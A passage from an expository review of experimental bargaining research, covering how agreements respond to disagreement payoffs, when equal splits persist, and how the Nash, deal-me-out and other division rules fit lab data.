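| Equal split of the cake | £2.50 | £2.50 | £0.50 | £2.00 | 20% |
| Demand game, average | £2.75 | £2.25 | £0.75 | £1.75 | 30% |
| Unstructured bargaining, average | £3.00 | £2.00 | £1.00 | £1.50 | 40% |
| Nash's solution | £3.25 | £1.75 | £1.25 | £1.25 | 50% |

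The regression estimates imply nearly the same numbers. The gap between the disagreement payoffs is £1.50, or 30% of the cake. With effects of 0.2 and −0.2, the favoured player gets 50% plus 0.2 × 30%, or 56%. With effects of 0.3 and −0.3, that player gets 59%.

So the stronger player takes home more money but gains less from the deal. In the demand game, the weaker player's gain is more than twice the stronger player's. In general, if $k$ is the combined effect and the two responses are equal in size, the favoured player falls short of the predicted share by

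$$\frac{(1-k)(d_f - d_u)}{2},$$

where $d_f$ and $d_u$ are the favoured and unfavoured players' disagreement payoffs. The shortfall grows with the gap between the two. When the payoffs are equal it disappears, so an experiment with equal disagreement payoffs could never detect a weak response, no matter how many subjects it had.

In the £5 case, the shortfall is about 50p in the demand game and 25p in unstructured bargaining. If the percentages are the same on a £20 cake, the favoured player gives up about £2 in the demand game and £1 in unstructured bargaining.

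### Would it have paid to ask for more?

In the demand game, whether the favoured player does well to ask for the theoretical £3.25 depends on what the other player asks for. A favoured player who asks for £2.75 may therefore not be giving up money.

Take the same £5 cake, and suppose that each player considers only the equal split and the Nash split. The favoured player can demand £2.50, which is safe, because the other player will ask for £2.50 or £1.75 and both leave room for it. Or the favoured player can demand £3.25, which works only if the other asks for £1.75. If the other asks for £2.50, the demands clash and the favoured player gets £2.00. With $q$ as the probability that the other asks for £1.75, the higher demand is better when

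$$2.00 + 1.25q > 2.50,$$

which means that $q$ has to be above 40%.

The other player's safe demand is £1.75. Asking for £2.50 gets £2.50 if the favoured player also asks for half, and 50p if not. The safe demand is better if the favoured player is more than 37.5% likely to ask for £3.25.

A player who had no idea which of the two splits to expect, and so put the odds at 50–50, would choose the Nash split in either role. This is the idea behind risk dominance, which selects the Nash split in this game. But players who have watched others ask for half for several rounds may put the chance of a Nash demand at 10%, which makes asking for half the better choice in either role. An equal split can therefore persist even among selfish players who respond sensibly to each other.

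Anbarci and Feltovich cite Feltovich and Swierzbinski's experiment as evidence that uncertainty in the demand game draws agreements towards equal splits. Their own 2013 results fit this, since the response of agreements to changes in disagreement payoffs rose from about 40% to about 60% of the predicted size when players could make and accept proposals.

That closes a third of the gap. The remaining 40 points are harder to explain by guesswork, because in the unstructured game the favoured player can propose £3.25, see whether the other player accepts, and still agree to less before time runs out. Players still don't know how long the other side will hold out, but one failed proposal doesn't rule out a deal.

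### Other experiments that varied bargaining position

Few experimenters have varied bargaining position over enough levels to estimate a slope. The earliest case that Anbarci and Feltovich found was Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*. Their subjects made alternating offers, as in Rubinstein's game, and the experimenters varied five things:

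- how much the cake lost value with delay
- the probability that the talks would break down
- the second mover's outside option
- whether a player could leave unilaterally
- which player moved first

Each had two possible values, giving 32 combinations. These led to only 16 different predictions, so some combinations that looked different to the subjects should have produced the same outcome.

The data largely contradicted the predictions, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour differed more between conditions when the theory predicted a larger difference. Anbarci and Feltovich put the response at 48% to 88% of the predicted size, depending on the player (first or second mover) and the measure (payoffs or opening demands).

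The percentages from these experiments compare the actual change in behaviour between conditions with the predicted change, so a theory can do well on this measure and still predict the wrong outcome in each condition. Suppose theory predicts that the first mover will get 40% of the cake in one condition and 80% in another. If the actual averages are 50% and 80%, the response is 75% of the predicted change, although one forecast is off by 10 points. If the averages are 20% and 60%, the response is exactly as predicted, but both forecasts are 20 points too high.

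Fischer, Güth and Pull (2007), in *Is there As-if-Bargaining?*, came closer to the 2013 design by varying only the disagreement payoffs. They studied whether people choose their demands the same way in a demand game as in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other can only accept or reject it.

Their demand game let each player name two amounts, an ambitious demand and a fallback. Say the cake is £10, Ann names £7 and £5, and Ben names £6 and £4.50. The ambitious demands total £13, which is more than the cake, but the fallbacks total £9.50, so Ann gets £5 and Ben gets £4.50. They would have received their disagreement payoffs only if the fallbacks had also totalled more than £10.

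Fischer, Güth and Pull used eleven disagreement points. Whenever one player's disagreement payoff went up, the other's went down by the same amount, so the data show only the combined effect of the two changes. Anbarci and Feltovich calculated this effect as about 0.71 for ambitious demands and 0.78 for fallback demands.

They found a figure of 76% for proposers in the ultimatum game, where the prediction comes from different reasoning. A selfish responder accepts anything better than their disagreement payoff, so the proposer should demand everything else. The predicted demand therefore falls by a pound for each pound added to the responder's disagreement payoff, and the proposer's own disagreement payoff makes no difference. Moving a pound from the responder's disagreement payoff to the proposer's raises the predicted demand by a pound, as it does in the demand game, so the two percentages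 have the same benchmark.

These recalculated figures need some caution, because the 2011 working paper gave a response only about half as large for the same experiment. It is easy to gain or lose a factor of two when payoffs move in opposite directions. Shifting £1 from Ben to Ann raises Ann's payoff by £1 but changes the gap between their payoffs by £2, so the slope per pound of gap is half the slope per pound of Ann's payoff. Fischer, Güth and Pull also report that subjects' reactions to the changing payoffs differed significantly between the two games, whereas the recalculated percentages differ by only a few points. Only a minority of their subjects played both games in the same way.

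The other ultimatum experiment in the comparison, by Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2013), found a weaker response. Anbarci and Feltovich report that proposers' offers moved 45% as much as predicted and responders' minimum acceptable offers moved 55% as much.

The figure for responders is especially informative because uncertainty about the other player can't explain it. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above their disagreement payoff, whatever they think of the proposer. If that payoff rises by £1, the lowest offer they accept should also rise by £1, but it rose by about 55p. Proposers had to guess what responders would accept. If they expected responders' minimums to rise by only about half as much as the payoff, it made sense to adjust their offers by a similar amount.

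| Experiment | Procedure | What the experimenters varied | Outcome | Response as a share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013 | Nash demand game | Disagreement payoffs | Bargaining outcome | About 40% |
| Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013 | Unstructured bargaining | Disagreement payoffs | Bargaining outcome | About 60% |
| Kahn and Murnighan | Alternating offers | Five features, including outside options and breakdown risk | Payoffs and opening demands | 48–88% |
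| Fischer, Güth and Pull | Demand game with a fallback demand | Disagreement payoffs | Ambitious and fallback demands | About 71% and 78% |
| Fischer, Güth and Pull | Ultimatum game | Disagreement payoffs | Proposers' demands | About 76% |
| Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues | Ultimatum game | Disagreement payoffs | Offers and minimum acceptable offers | 45% and 55% |

Every figure is below 100% across four quite different designs, and that consistency is better evidence than any single percentage. The procedures can't be reliably ranked by these numbers, because the two ultimatum experiments differ by 20 to 30 points even though the basic game is the same. Some of the variation must therefore come from other details of the design.

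One such detail is the range of the disagreement payoffs. In the 2013 experiment, an equal split was always profitable for both players. Fischer, Güth and Pull included a few cases in which one player's disagreement payoff was more than half the cake, so an equal split would have cost that player money. These cases were too few for a rigorous comparison, but they may have raised the average response. Anbarci and Feltovich later built an experiment around such cases.

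The fallback demand could also matter, because a player who can open with £7 and still reach a deal at £5 risks less by opening high than a player in the ordinary demand game. If so, the two-demand game belongs between the ordinary demand game and unstructured bargaining, and its high figures still need another explanation.

Kahn and Murnighan's range is the hardest to compare with the others because their conditions mix outside options with the risk of breakdown. A single percentage for all 32 combinations can't show whether subjects responded too little to the risk of breakdown or too much to outside options they should have ignored.

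It also matters whether the researcher measures agreements or payoffs. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of pairs reach an agreement, that this fraction doesn't depend on the disagreement payoffs, and that agreements have a combined effect of $k$. The pairs that fail simply receive their disagreement payoffs, which rise pound for pound with themselves. For average payoffs over all pairs, the combined effect is then

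$$s\,k + (1 - s).$$

With $k = 0.4$ and a quarter of the pairs failing to agree, average payoffs change by 0.55 for each unit change in the disagreement payoff. This is higher than 0.4 only because the failed pairs receive their disagreement payoffs, not because anyone bargained harder. A game with many failures can therefore show a stronger response in payoffs than in agreements.

### Does it matter how people got their position?

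The 2013 experiment assigned the better disagreement payoff at random. The favoured player might have felt awkward about pressing an unearned advantage, and the other player might have refused to give way to it. By contrast, people who negotiate over a salary or a house have often worked for their alternative.

*Is earned bargaining power more fully exploited?* (Feltovich, 2019) compared three treatments. In the first, subjects earned their disagreement payoffs through their performance on a task. In the second, they did the same task, but the payoffs were random. In the third, the payoffs were random and there was no task.

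Subjects responded more to changes in bargaining position when they had earned that position. Subjects in the second treatment had also put in the work, so if effort alone had made people bargain harder, they should have responded as strongly as those who had earned their position. Their response was often somewhat stronger than in the treatment without a task, but the difference was usually not statistically significant.

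Part of the shortfall in 2013 may therefore come from how subjects received their payoffs. If so, the 40% and 60% figures are too low for people who believe they earned their fallback. But luck can't explain all the differences between the experiments in the table, because the subjects of Fischer, Güth and Pull didn't earn their disagreement payoffs either, and by the recalculated figures they responded about three-quarters as much as predicted.

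### Wages and unemployment benefits

The closest field evidence comes from wages. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer, Young and Zweimüller (2020) studied four large reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria. If the value of being unemployed is the worker's disagreement payoff, higher benefits should raise the wages of people who have jobs. The usual Nash model predicts an increase of 24 to 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefits, but they estimated less than one cent and could rule out anything above three. The weak response seen in the laboratory is one possible explanation, but even half the predicted increase would be 12 to 24 cents. Another is that unemployment is an outside option that hardly anyone with a decent job would take, in which case deal-me-out predicts no change in the wage. This fits the near-zero effect better, but it doesn't prove that credibility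 is the reason, because employers may set many wages without bargaining with each worker.

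## When do bargainers use a stronger position in full?

In the 2013 experiment, neither player would ever have lost money by accepting an equal split of the cake, and Anbarci and Feltovich suspected that this was one reason for the weak response. In the experiment for their 2017 paper, one player in about a quarter of the pairs had a disagreement payoff of more than half the cake, and so would have lost money by accepting an equal split. They say such a player has dominant bargaining power.

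### Earning a disagreement payoff

The 176 subjects, mostly students, bargained over £10 at the University of Aberdeen. Before each bargain, they had five minutes to turn strings of letters into numbers, using a key on the screen. Each string they encoded correctly added 15p to their disagreement payoff, so a player needed 34 strings to get above £5.

Half the subjects had strings averaging 3.5 or 4.5 letters, depending on the round, and the other half had strings averaging 6.5 or 7.5. The experimenters didn't tell subjects about this difference, because they wanted them to think of their disagreement payoffs as the result of skill and effort. The two disagreement payoffs in each pair added up to less than £10, so there was always something to gain from a deal. One player had dominant bargaining power in 105 of the 440 pairs.

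Each subject bargained five times, each time with a randomly chosen, anonymous opponent. Both players saw both disagreement payoffs before they started. Half played the Nash demand game. The rest played the unstructured game, in which they had two minutes to make and accept proposals but could send no other messages. The instructions called the fallback payments "outside options", but subjects also received them when demands clashed or time ran out, so they were disagreement payoffs in the strict sense.

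Dominant bargaining power depended heavily on the length of the strings. It occurred in about half the pairs when the advantaged player had the shorter task, and in about 6% when that player had the longer one. The same person could therefore have dominant power in one round and lose it in another, so the comparison isn't simply between fast and slow encoders.

Practice is unlikely to explain much, although 90 of the 105 cases fell in rounds 5 to 8 of a ten-round session, when subjects had more practice than in the first four rounds. Anbarci and Feltovich controlled for the stage of the session, and the response to disagreement payoffs rose only slightly over time, if at all.

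### Why the equal split and the game should matter

If two players with disagreement payoffs of £4 and £2 bargain over £10, Nash's formula gives them £6 and £4, but £5 each would also leave both better off than disagreement. If the first player's disagreement payoff rises to £6, Nash's formula gives them £7 and £3, and £5 each would leave the first player £1 worse off than disagreement. Players who had relied on "half each" to guess what the other would accept then need a different guess. Anbarci and Feltovich expected many to split the surplus equally instead, which implies a combined effect of 1.

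A 2001 experiment by Werner Güth, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller gives some reason to think that people are especially drawn to an equal split. The person proposing how to divide a sum of money had only two options: keep 85%, or keep a smaller share that was 45%, 50% or 55%, depending on the treatment. Proposers chose 85% substantially less often when the alternative was 50% than when it was 45% or 55%. If they had simply been weighing their own money against generosity, the rate at which they chose 85% in the 50% treatment should have fallen between the rates in the other two.

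The choice of game should matter because bargainers have to guess more in the demand game, which makes half the cake the safer demand. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had already found that bargainers responded more strongly in the unstructured game, but only with disagreement payoffs below half the cake.

### What the bargainers agreed on

Equal splits made up 54% of agreements in the demand game and 42% in the unstructured game when neither player had dominant bargaining power, but 5% and 8% when one player did. Given the number of pairs, those last two percentages represent at most six agreements in total. Nearly all pairs who reached a deal avoided an equal split when it would have meant a loss for one player.

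Bargainers also responded more strongly to disagreement payoffs. The table gives the combined effect for pairs that reached an agreement, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Nash demand game | Unstructured bargaining game |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player has dominant bargaining power | 0.25 (0.05 to 0.46) | 0.68 (0.47 to 0.88) |
| One player has dominant bargaining power | 0.72 (0.55 to 0.89) | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.02) |

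Moving £1 of disagreement payoff from one player to the other moved the division by about 25p in the demand game without dominant bargaining power, and by about 87p in the unstructured game with dominant bargaining power. Of the four estimates, only the 87p is statistically compatible with the predicted £1.

The estimate is also compatible with 75p. Anbarci and Feltovich caution against concluding too much from a failure to reject the theory, though they knew of no other experiment that had found an approximately full response. The estimate is slightly lower, at 0.82, if we include the last demands of pairs that failed to agree, measured as the lowest amount each player had asked for. On that measure, the increase from 0.67 without dominant bargaining power could be due to chance. The difference between the two games in the bottom row of the table could also be due to chance.

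The evidence is much stronger that the top-left case is unusual. Either letting players make repeated proposals or removing the profitable equal split raised the response from about a quarter of the predicted size to about 70%. With both changes, the response was below the 114% expected if each had kept its full effect, so their effects partly overlap. This may be because both changes make bargainers less likely to settle on the equal split, but some overlap would also occur if bargainers stopped at the theoretical prediction.

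Because of this weak response, the stronger players got less from agreements than Nash's formula would give them. In the demand game, the favoured players' disagreement payoffs averaged £4.33 and their opponents' £2.53. For a pair with those payoffs, the formula gives the favoured player £5.90. In the pairs that agreed, favoured players got £5.07 on average and their opponents £4.40, leaving 53p unclaimed. In 38% of pairs, the demands clashed and there was no deal.

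In the unstructured game, 80% of pairs agreed, and favoured players got £5.60 on average, compared with a prediction of about £5.85 for the average disagreement payoffs. Lack of time doesn't seem to have caused most of the failures to agree, because two-thirds of the bargainers who didn't agree made no proposal in the last 30 seconds.

### A full response is not the same as half the surplus

When one player has dominant bargaining power, deal-me-out also implies a combined effect of 1, so an estimate close to 1 doesn't show that the players split the surplus equally.

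With disagreement payoffs of £6 and £2, Nash's solution gives the stronger player £7 and deal-me-out gives £6. If the payoffs change to £6.50 and £1.50, Nash's solution gives £7.50 and deal-me-out gives £6.50. The stronger player's share rises by 50p under both rules, but under deal-me-out the weaker player still gets the whole surplus.

Averaging over both players hides the difference between deal-me-out and Nash's solution, even if we look at the own and opponent effects separately. Under deal-me-out, only the stronger player's disagreement payoff affects the division, but the average own effect is still 0.5 and the average opponent effect −0.5, the same as in Nash's solution.

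The 0.87 could therefore come from players who switched to splitting the surplus equally, as Anbarci and Feltovich conjectured. It could also come from players who still wanted the most equal division that left the stronger player no worse off than no deal. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how much of the surplus the stronger player got in the pairs with dominant bargaining power.

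### Equal splits at a loss

In an earlier experiment, people often did agree to an equal split even though one of them could have had far more by refusing. *The Coase Theorem* (Hoffman and Spitzer, 1982) tested Ronald Coase's argument that legal liability for harm makes no difference to what people produce and consume if they can bargain without cost. The test required pairs of people who could gain by cooperating but had different rights, and Hoffman and Spitzer chose at random which person in each pair had the better position.

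Anbarci and Feltovich report that if a pair failed to agree, the stronger person would get between 79% and 85% of the cake, and the other between nothing and 8%. A substantial number of pairs still split the cake equally. On a £10 cake, someone who would get £7.90 without an agreement gives up £2.90 by accepting half. Nash's formula would give that person £8.95 if the other would get nothing without an agreement.

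Anbarci and Feltovich suggest that anonymity explains why this result differs from the one in Aberdeen, where equal splits almost disappeared once they cost money. Hoffman and Spitzer's subjects bargained face to face, and those who reached an agreement had to sign a record sheet together. In Aberdeen, subjects sat in the same room but didn't know which of the others they were bargaining with.

Suppose that taking advantage of someone in person carries an embarrassment that a player would pay $e$ to avoid. A player with disagreement payoff $d$ who has to choose between an equal split of a cake $M$ and walking away will accept the split if

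$$e > d - \frac{M}{2}.$$

A player with £7.90 to fall back on would accept the equal split only if avoiding the embarrassment, $e$, is worth more than £2.90 to them. That is plausible for a student who has to look at the other person and then sign a sheet recording what each of them got. If the players never learn who their opponents are, $e$ may be close to zero, and a player would then reject an equal split that paid even slightly less than their disagreement payoff. An experimenter who records only the money would wrongly conclude that the student who accepted the equal split ignored their disagreement payoff, when avoiding embarrassment mattered more to them.

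Other experiments give this explanation some support. Anbarci and Feltovich cite 2009 work by James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim, whose subjects seemed to stay closer to an equal split when others could blame them, rather than bad luck, for an unequal one.

In a 1985 follow-up, Hoffman and Spitzer varied whether the stronger person won that position in a game of skill or got it at random, and whether the instructions made clear that taking advantage of it was acceptable. According to Anbarci and Feltovich, subjects took advantage of their position only when they had both won it and received those instructions, and the instructions mattered more. Even then, the stronger person got less on average than they would have without a deal. The subjects were not anonymous, and social approval evidently mattered to them.

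These results don't isolate the effect of anonymity, because the Aberdeen experiment also differed from the 1982 experiment in other ways. Subjects in Aberdeen had at least partly earned their disagreement payoffs. The payoffs were also less lopsided, but that should have made equal splits more common in Aberdeen, since they cost the stronger player less. A direct test would have some pairs bargain face to face and others anonymously, with the same disagreement payoffs.

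### Earning a position, and contributing to the cake

Whether bargainers earned their position seems to matter less than which game they play or whether an equal split is still profitable. Feltovich found that bargainers responded more when they had earned their positions, but Anbarci and Feltovich describe the increase as small. Their own subjects had earned their payoffs and still responded only a quarter as much as predicted in the demand game without dominant bargaining power.

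People can also feel entitled to a larger share because they contributed more to the total. Feltovich and Nicholas (2025), in *Contributions, threats, and bargaining*, registered an experiment that compares this source of entitlement with a better disagreement payoff. Each player contributes an amount, and the players bargain over double the total. A coin toss decides whether the larger contributor gets the larger or the smaller disagreement payoff. Players who do well at a task earn the larger contribution in one treatment and the larger disagreement payoff in the other.

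For example, suppose Ann contributes £3 and Ben £1, so the cake is £8. Ann's disagreement payoff is £1 and Ben's is £3. Nash's formula does not depend on the contributions and gives Ann £3 and Ben £5. Dividing in proportion to the contributions gives Ann £6 and Ben £2.

Feltovich and Nicholas plan to recruit 600 people online, and their June 2025 registration contains no results. Their design uses the demand game, and neither disagreement payoff can exceed half the cake. Subjects in Aberdeen responded least under these conditions. If the combined effect is again 0.25, Ben's better disagreement payoff will raise his share by only 25p above an equal split, instead of the predicted £1. A finding that contributions matter more under these conditions might not carry over to unstructured bargaining or to players with dominant bargaining power.

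### Talk, private information and complexity

The Aberdeen subjects couldn't send messages, so the experiment doesn't show how talking would have affected the bargaining. Anbarci and Feltovich thought a player with the better disagreement payoff could use messages to argue for a larger share, but that talking might also make the two players feel closer and more inclined to split equally.

*An experimental Nash program* provides some evidence for the second possibility from group bargaining, where a player's position depends on how much they add to the coalitions they could join, rather than on a disagreement payoff alone. Players divided the total equally more often when they could chat freely. Under less rigid bargaining procedures, groups were also more likely to form a single coalition of everyone, and they wasted less of the available money. So a change that makes a deal easier to reach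 need not increase the stronger player's share, and the unstructured game's better results than the demand game's are not enough reason to expect chat to raise the 0.87.

Private information is a more basic obstacle. Both players in Aberdeen could see exactly what the other would get without a deal, but in many negotiations people know only their own fallback and can exaggerate it. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, a theoretical paper from 2022, proves that in some such cases, if the parties always reach a deal, the division cannot depend on disagreement payoffs at all.

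Suppose Ann is bargaining over a sum of money and agreement is certain. She never receives her disagreement payoff, so its true value doesn't affect what she gets, and she will claim whichever value brings her the largest expected share. A rule for dividing the money therefore leaves her no reason to lie only if it gives her the same expected share whatever she claims. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) extends this result to other bargaining problems in which the two disagreement payoffs are statistically independent.

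A rule can respond to Ann's claim only if some deals fail. Say that Ben has no fallback, and Ann has either nothing or £6. The cake is £10, and an arbitrator wants to follow Nash's formula by giving Ann £5 in the first case and £8 in the second. If the arbitrator completes the deal with probability $p$ when she claims to have £6, an Ann who has nothing will tell the truth only if

$$8p \le 5.$$

So $p$ can be at most 62.5%. When Ann has £6, the deal must fail at least 37.5% of the time, and each failure wastes the £4 surplus. With an equal split of £5 each, nobody would need to check her claim, but Ann would refuse the split if she had £6. Always giving Ann £6 would work in both cases, but her claim would then have no effect on what she gets.

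A weak response to disagreement payoffs may thus be unavoidable when nobody can verify them. Lack of verification can't explain the weak response in Aberdeen, where the computer displayed both payoffs. A registered experiment, *Bargaining and Conflict with Private Information and Communication*, compares how the same people bargain with and without free-form chat. It could show whether talking helps when bargainers know less about each other.

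Even with full information, bargainers may find it hard to tell who has the stronger position. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) studies this with three people who divide a sum by majority vote and receive unequal default payments if they pass no proposal. The proposer needs only one other vote. When there is a single round, the proposer can win that vote with a smaller offer to the member whose default share is 5%, because that member would receive little if the proposal failed.

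If a second round is possible, the member whose default share is 90% should instead be the one who accepts a smaller offer in the first round. Their high default means they would vote only for a large offer in the last round, so the last proposer will probably leave them out and seek someone else's vote. Knowing this, they should accept a modest offer earlier. Subjects have to reason backwards from the final round to see this, and they played the same game 15 or 20 times, which gave them a chance to learn.

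Harder games led to more equal divisions. People may share equally when they can't work out how strong their position is, but players who saw £4 on the screen for themselves and £2 for their opponent had no difficulty working this out.

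## Which division rule fits the agreements best?

Two rules can predict the same combined effect and still divide the money differently, so we have to compare their predictions with the actual agreements to choose between them. Navarro and Veszteg did this for six rules, using 1,055 agreements from experiments in Paris and Tokyo.

### Bargaining over hens

Their 210 subjects, nearly all students, owned imaginary chicken farms. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens between their farms, and they could chat and make as many proposals as they liked. A hen laid one or two eggs, depending on the farm, and each egg earned its owner one euro cent in Paris or one yen in Tokyo. In some problems, one farm paid a 66% tax on earnings above a limit. If the pair didn't agree, each farm got between 30 and 90 hens.

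Subjects knew all of this about both farms, and a calculator on the screen showed what any division would pay each of them. They faced twelve problems, each with a new anonymous partner. Because hens could be worth more to one farm than to the other, an equal number of hens often meant unequal earnings.

The table lists the axioms that Navarro and Veszteg tested.

| Axiom | What it requires | Result |
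|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | No other agreement makes one party better off and the other no worse off | 99% of agreements used all 150 hens |
| Symmetry | Parties in identical positions get the same | 94 of 105 pairs with identical farms chose equal numbers |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Losing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the agreement | Taxes on earnings above the usual agreements made little difference |
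| Individual monotonicity | A party does not gain when its own possibilities shrink and the other's best possible payoff stays the same | Taxes that ruled out the usual agreements cost the taxed party more than 10 cents or yen |
| Scale invariance | Changing what a hen is worth to one party does not change the division of hens | Subjects gave fewer hens to the farm with more eggs per hen |
| Individual rationality | Nobody accepts less than their disagreement payoff | True of 85% of agreements, but only 47% in one problem |
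| Midpoint domination | Both parties do at least as well as they would on average if a coin toss decided who dictates the deal | 89% of agreements passed a weaker test |

Navarro and Veszteg regard the first four as confirmed. The last three results are harder to interpret.

### Three axioms that need more care

When hens on both farms laid one egg each and each farm would get 30 hens if the pair failed to agree, 90 of the 105 pairs agreed on 75 hens each. When one farm's hens laid two eggs instead, scale invariance still predicted 75 hens each. But only 15 of the 92 pairs that agreed chose that split, while 59 gave the two-egg farm 50 hens and the other farm 100, so that both owners earned 100 eggs.

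This is strong evidence that people compare earnings, but the scale invariance axiom is about the units of utility. If I care about what you earn, doubling the value of your hens does more than rescale your utility. The result therefore rejects the combination of scale invariance and the assumption that people care only about their own money. It may also depend on subjects being able to see each other's earnings.

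In five problems, equal earnings would have violated individual rationality by paying one party less than no deal. In two of them, more than half the agreements left someone worse off than if they had clicked the button to quit, and many of these agreements divided the money equally. Across all five problems, 82 of 404 agreements (about 20%) had exactly equal earnings.

That is more than in Aberdeen, where equal splits made up 5% to 8% of agreements when they meant a loss for one player. Both experiments were anonymous, so anonymity alone doesn't eliminate such splits. But the hen farmers could chat and hadn't earned their disagreement payoffs.

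Navarro and Veszteg suggest that people will pay for equality if the price is low enough. Equal earnings made up 32% of agreements when they cost the stronger party 17% of their disagreement payoff, 19% when they cost 44%, and none when they cost 62%. The pattern is plausible, but it is less regular than these percentages make it look. The 32% combines two problems with the same percentage cost, in which the shares were 44% and 18%. In the problem where no agreement gave equal earnings, equality required an awkward 116–34 split of the hens. Three pairs in Paris agreed on 115–35, which left their earnings within two cents of each other.

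The figure for midpoint domination is too high. Suppose one party can fall back on 90 hens and the other on 30, and every hen lays one egg. If a coin toss decides who dictates the deal, the stronger party gets either 120 or 90 hens, an average of 105, and the weaker party gets either 60 or 30, an average of 45. The only division that gives both parties at least these averages is 105–45, which is what split-the-difference predicts.

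Navarro and Veszteg's test requires only that each party get at least half of the most it could get in a deal that nobody would refuse. Here, that means at least 60 hens for the stronger party and 30 for the weaker one. All 76 agreements in this problem passed, including 14 equal splits that cost the stronger party money. Only 15 would have passed the coin-toss version.

### How close the rules came

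The next table shows how far each rule's predictions were from the agreements, first over all twelve problems and then in the problem just described, where the disagreement payoffs were 90 and 30 and a hen was worth the same to both parties. Distances are in hens, on a graph with each farm's number of hens on its own axis. Moving one hen from one farm to the other changes the distance by about 1.4, so deal-me-out's average error of 11.73 is equivalent to about eight hens on the wrong farm.

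| Rule | Average distance, all problems | Exact matches, all problems | Average distance, 90–30 problem | Exact matches, 90–30 problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-me-out | 11.73 | 43.0% | 16.2 | 3.9% |
| Egalitarian | 15.17 | 24.4% | 14.0 | 19.7% |
| Nash | 17.29 | 27.7% | 14.0 | 19.7% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 17.29 | 12.7% | 14.0 | 19.7% |
| Equal division of earnings | 20.55 | 45.5% | 29.2 | 18.4% |
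| Proportional to disagreement payoffs | 22.96 | 19.3% | 23.8 | 0% |

Across the twelve problems, deal-me-out's predictions are closest to the agreements on average, but equal division has the most exact matches. The two rules predict the same agreement in seven of the problems, so most of deal-me-out's exact matches are equal divisions.

Equal division does badly on distance largely because of the problem where it predicted 116–34 and most pairs agreed on roughly 50–100. Without that problem, its average distance falls to about 15.5, slightly better than Nash's 16.9. Deal-me-out is still ahead, at 10.9. Navarro and Veszteg got a similar ranking when they repeated the experiment with 84 new subjects, who divided tokens instead of hens.

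Nash's solution is also at a disadvantage in this experiment because it ignores what a hen is worth to each party, and in most of the problems hens were worth more to one side. Many of its errors therefore arise because subjects equalised money rather than hens. These errors are weak evidence about how people divide a sum of money, where a pound is worth the same to both players.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has a different weakness. When Navarro and Veszteg taxed one of two identical farms on earnings above 75, that farm's largest possible gain fell, and the solution moved from 75–75 to 66–84. Of the 86 pairs that reached an agreement, 80 stayed at 75–75 and none chose 66–84.

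The 90–30 problem is the best comparison for bargaining over cash. Equal division predicts 75–75, deal-me-out predicts 90–60, and the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all predict split-the-difference, 105–45. Split-the-difference came slightly closer than deal-me-out, but the most common agreement was 100–50, chosen by a third of the pairs that agreed.

A 100–50 split gives the stronger party 10 of the 30 surplus hens, compared with 15 under split-the-difference and none under deal-me-out. Across all 76 agreements, the stronger party got an average of 95.6 hens, or 19% of the surplus. Without the 14 pairs who split the hens equally, the average rises to 100.3 hens, or about a third of the surplus. In 38 of the 76 agreements, the stronger party got some of the surplus but less than half, which neither rule predicts.

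Building a new rule around the one-third share would be risky. Subjects in every session faced the problems in the same order, and 100–50 had been the most common agreement in four earlier problems, where it gave both parties equal earnings. Some pairs may have settled on it in the 90–30 problem because it was familiar or because the numbers were round.

All these comparisons also leave out the 14% of pairs that never agreed. In 64% of those pairs, the party with the lower disagreement payoff refused to earn less than their partner, even when the partner's first offer would have left both better off than no deal. Looking only at agreements therefore understates how many people insisted on equality.

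### When equality costs money

Dividing earnings equally can reduce the total, unlike dividing a fixed cake equally. Two farms might share 150 hens, with each hen laying one egg on the first farm and two on the second. Their owners earn the same if the first farm gets 100 hens and the second gets 50, which produces 200 eggs in total. Giving each farm 75 hens would produce 225.

Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, studied how bargainers make this trade-off. Their 112 subjects bargained in pairs. Each pair had two minutes to chat and agree on one of two or three contracts, each with a fixed payment to each person. If they failed to agree, both got nothing, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of unequal disagreement payoffs.

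Almost all pairs chose equal earnings when no other contract had a higher total. As the total from the equal contract fell, fewer pairs chose it, and in some cases more than half settled on an unequal contract. Pairs also tended to avoid an equal contract, such as (40, 40), if another one paid both people more, such as (50, 80).

Galeotti and colleagues then kept the equal contract the same and raised the larger payment in the unequal contracts. As long as the equal contract was efficient, fewer pairs chose it, even though the alternatives were now more unequal. Experiments that divide a fixed total may therefore make equal splits look more attractive than they would be if equality reduced the total.

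They also found a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a pair can choose between (50, 50) and (40, 240), and we add a third contract, (240, 40). Under the axiom, a pair that would choose (50, 50) from all three should also choose it from the first two, so adding the third contract should never make equality more popular. But more pairs chose the equal contract when there were two unequal contracts instead of one, both on average and in most of the situations they compared. They explain this as a compromise effect, since (50, 50) is now between a contract that favours the first person and one that favours the second.

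Navarro and Veszteg's evidence for the axiom doesn't rule this out. Their comparison of identical farms with and without a tax was an easy test, because 75–75 still gave equal earnings and the highest possible total. Galeotti and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier experiment. Some of the other tax comparisons were harder, since equal earnings didn't maximise the total, but none of these added an alternative that made equal earnings a compromise. The violation also doesn't favour deal-me-out or equal division over Nash's solution, because all three satisfy the axiom.

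### What the slopes can and cannot separate

The 90–30 problem shows how bargainers shared the surplus. The slopes from Aberdeen don't, even where the combined effect came close to 1. Anbarci and Feltovich do not draw this conclusion in their 2017 paper, but it follows from the formulas for the two rules, which predict these responses to a £1 increase in a disagreement payoff:

| Whose share we measure | Split-the-difference: own effect, opponent effect | Deal-me-out: own effect, opponent effect |
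|---|---|---|
| Either party, if neither has dominant power | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| The party with dominant power | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0 |
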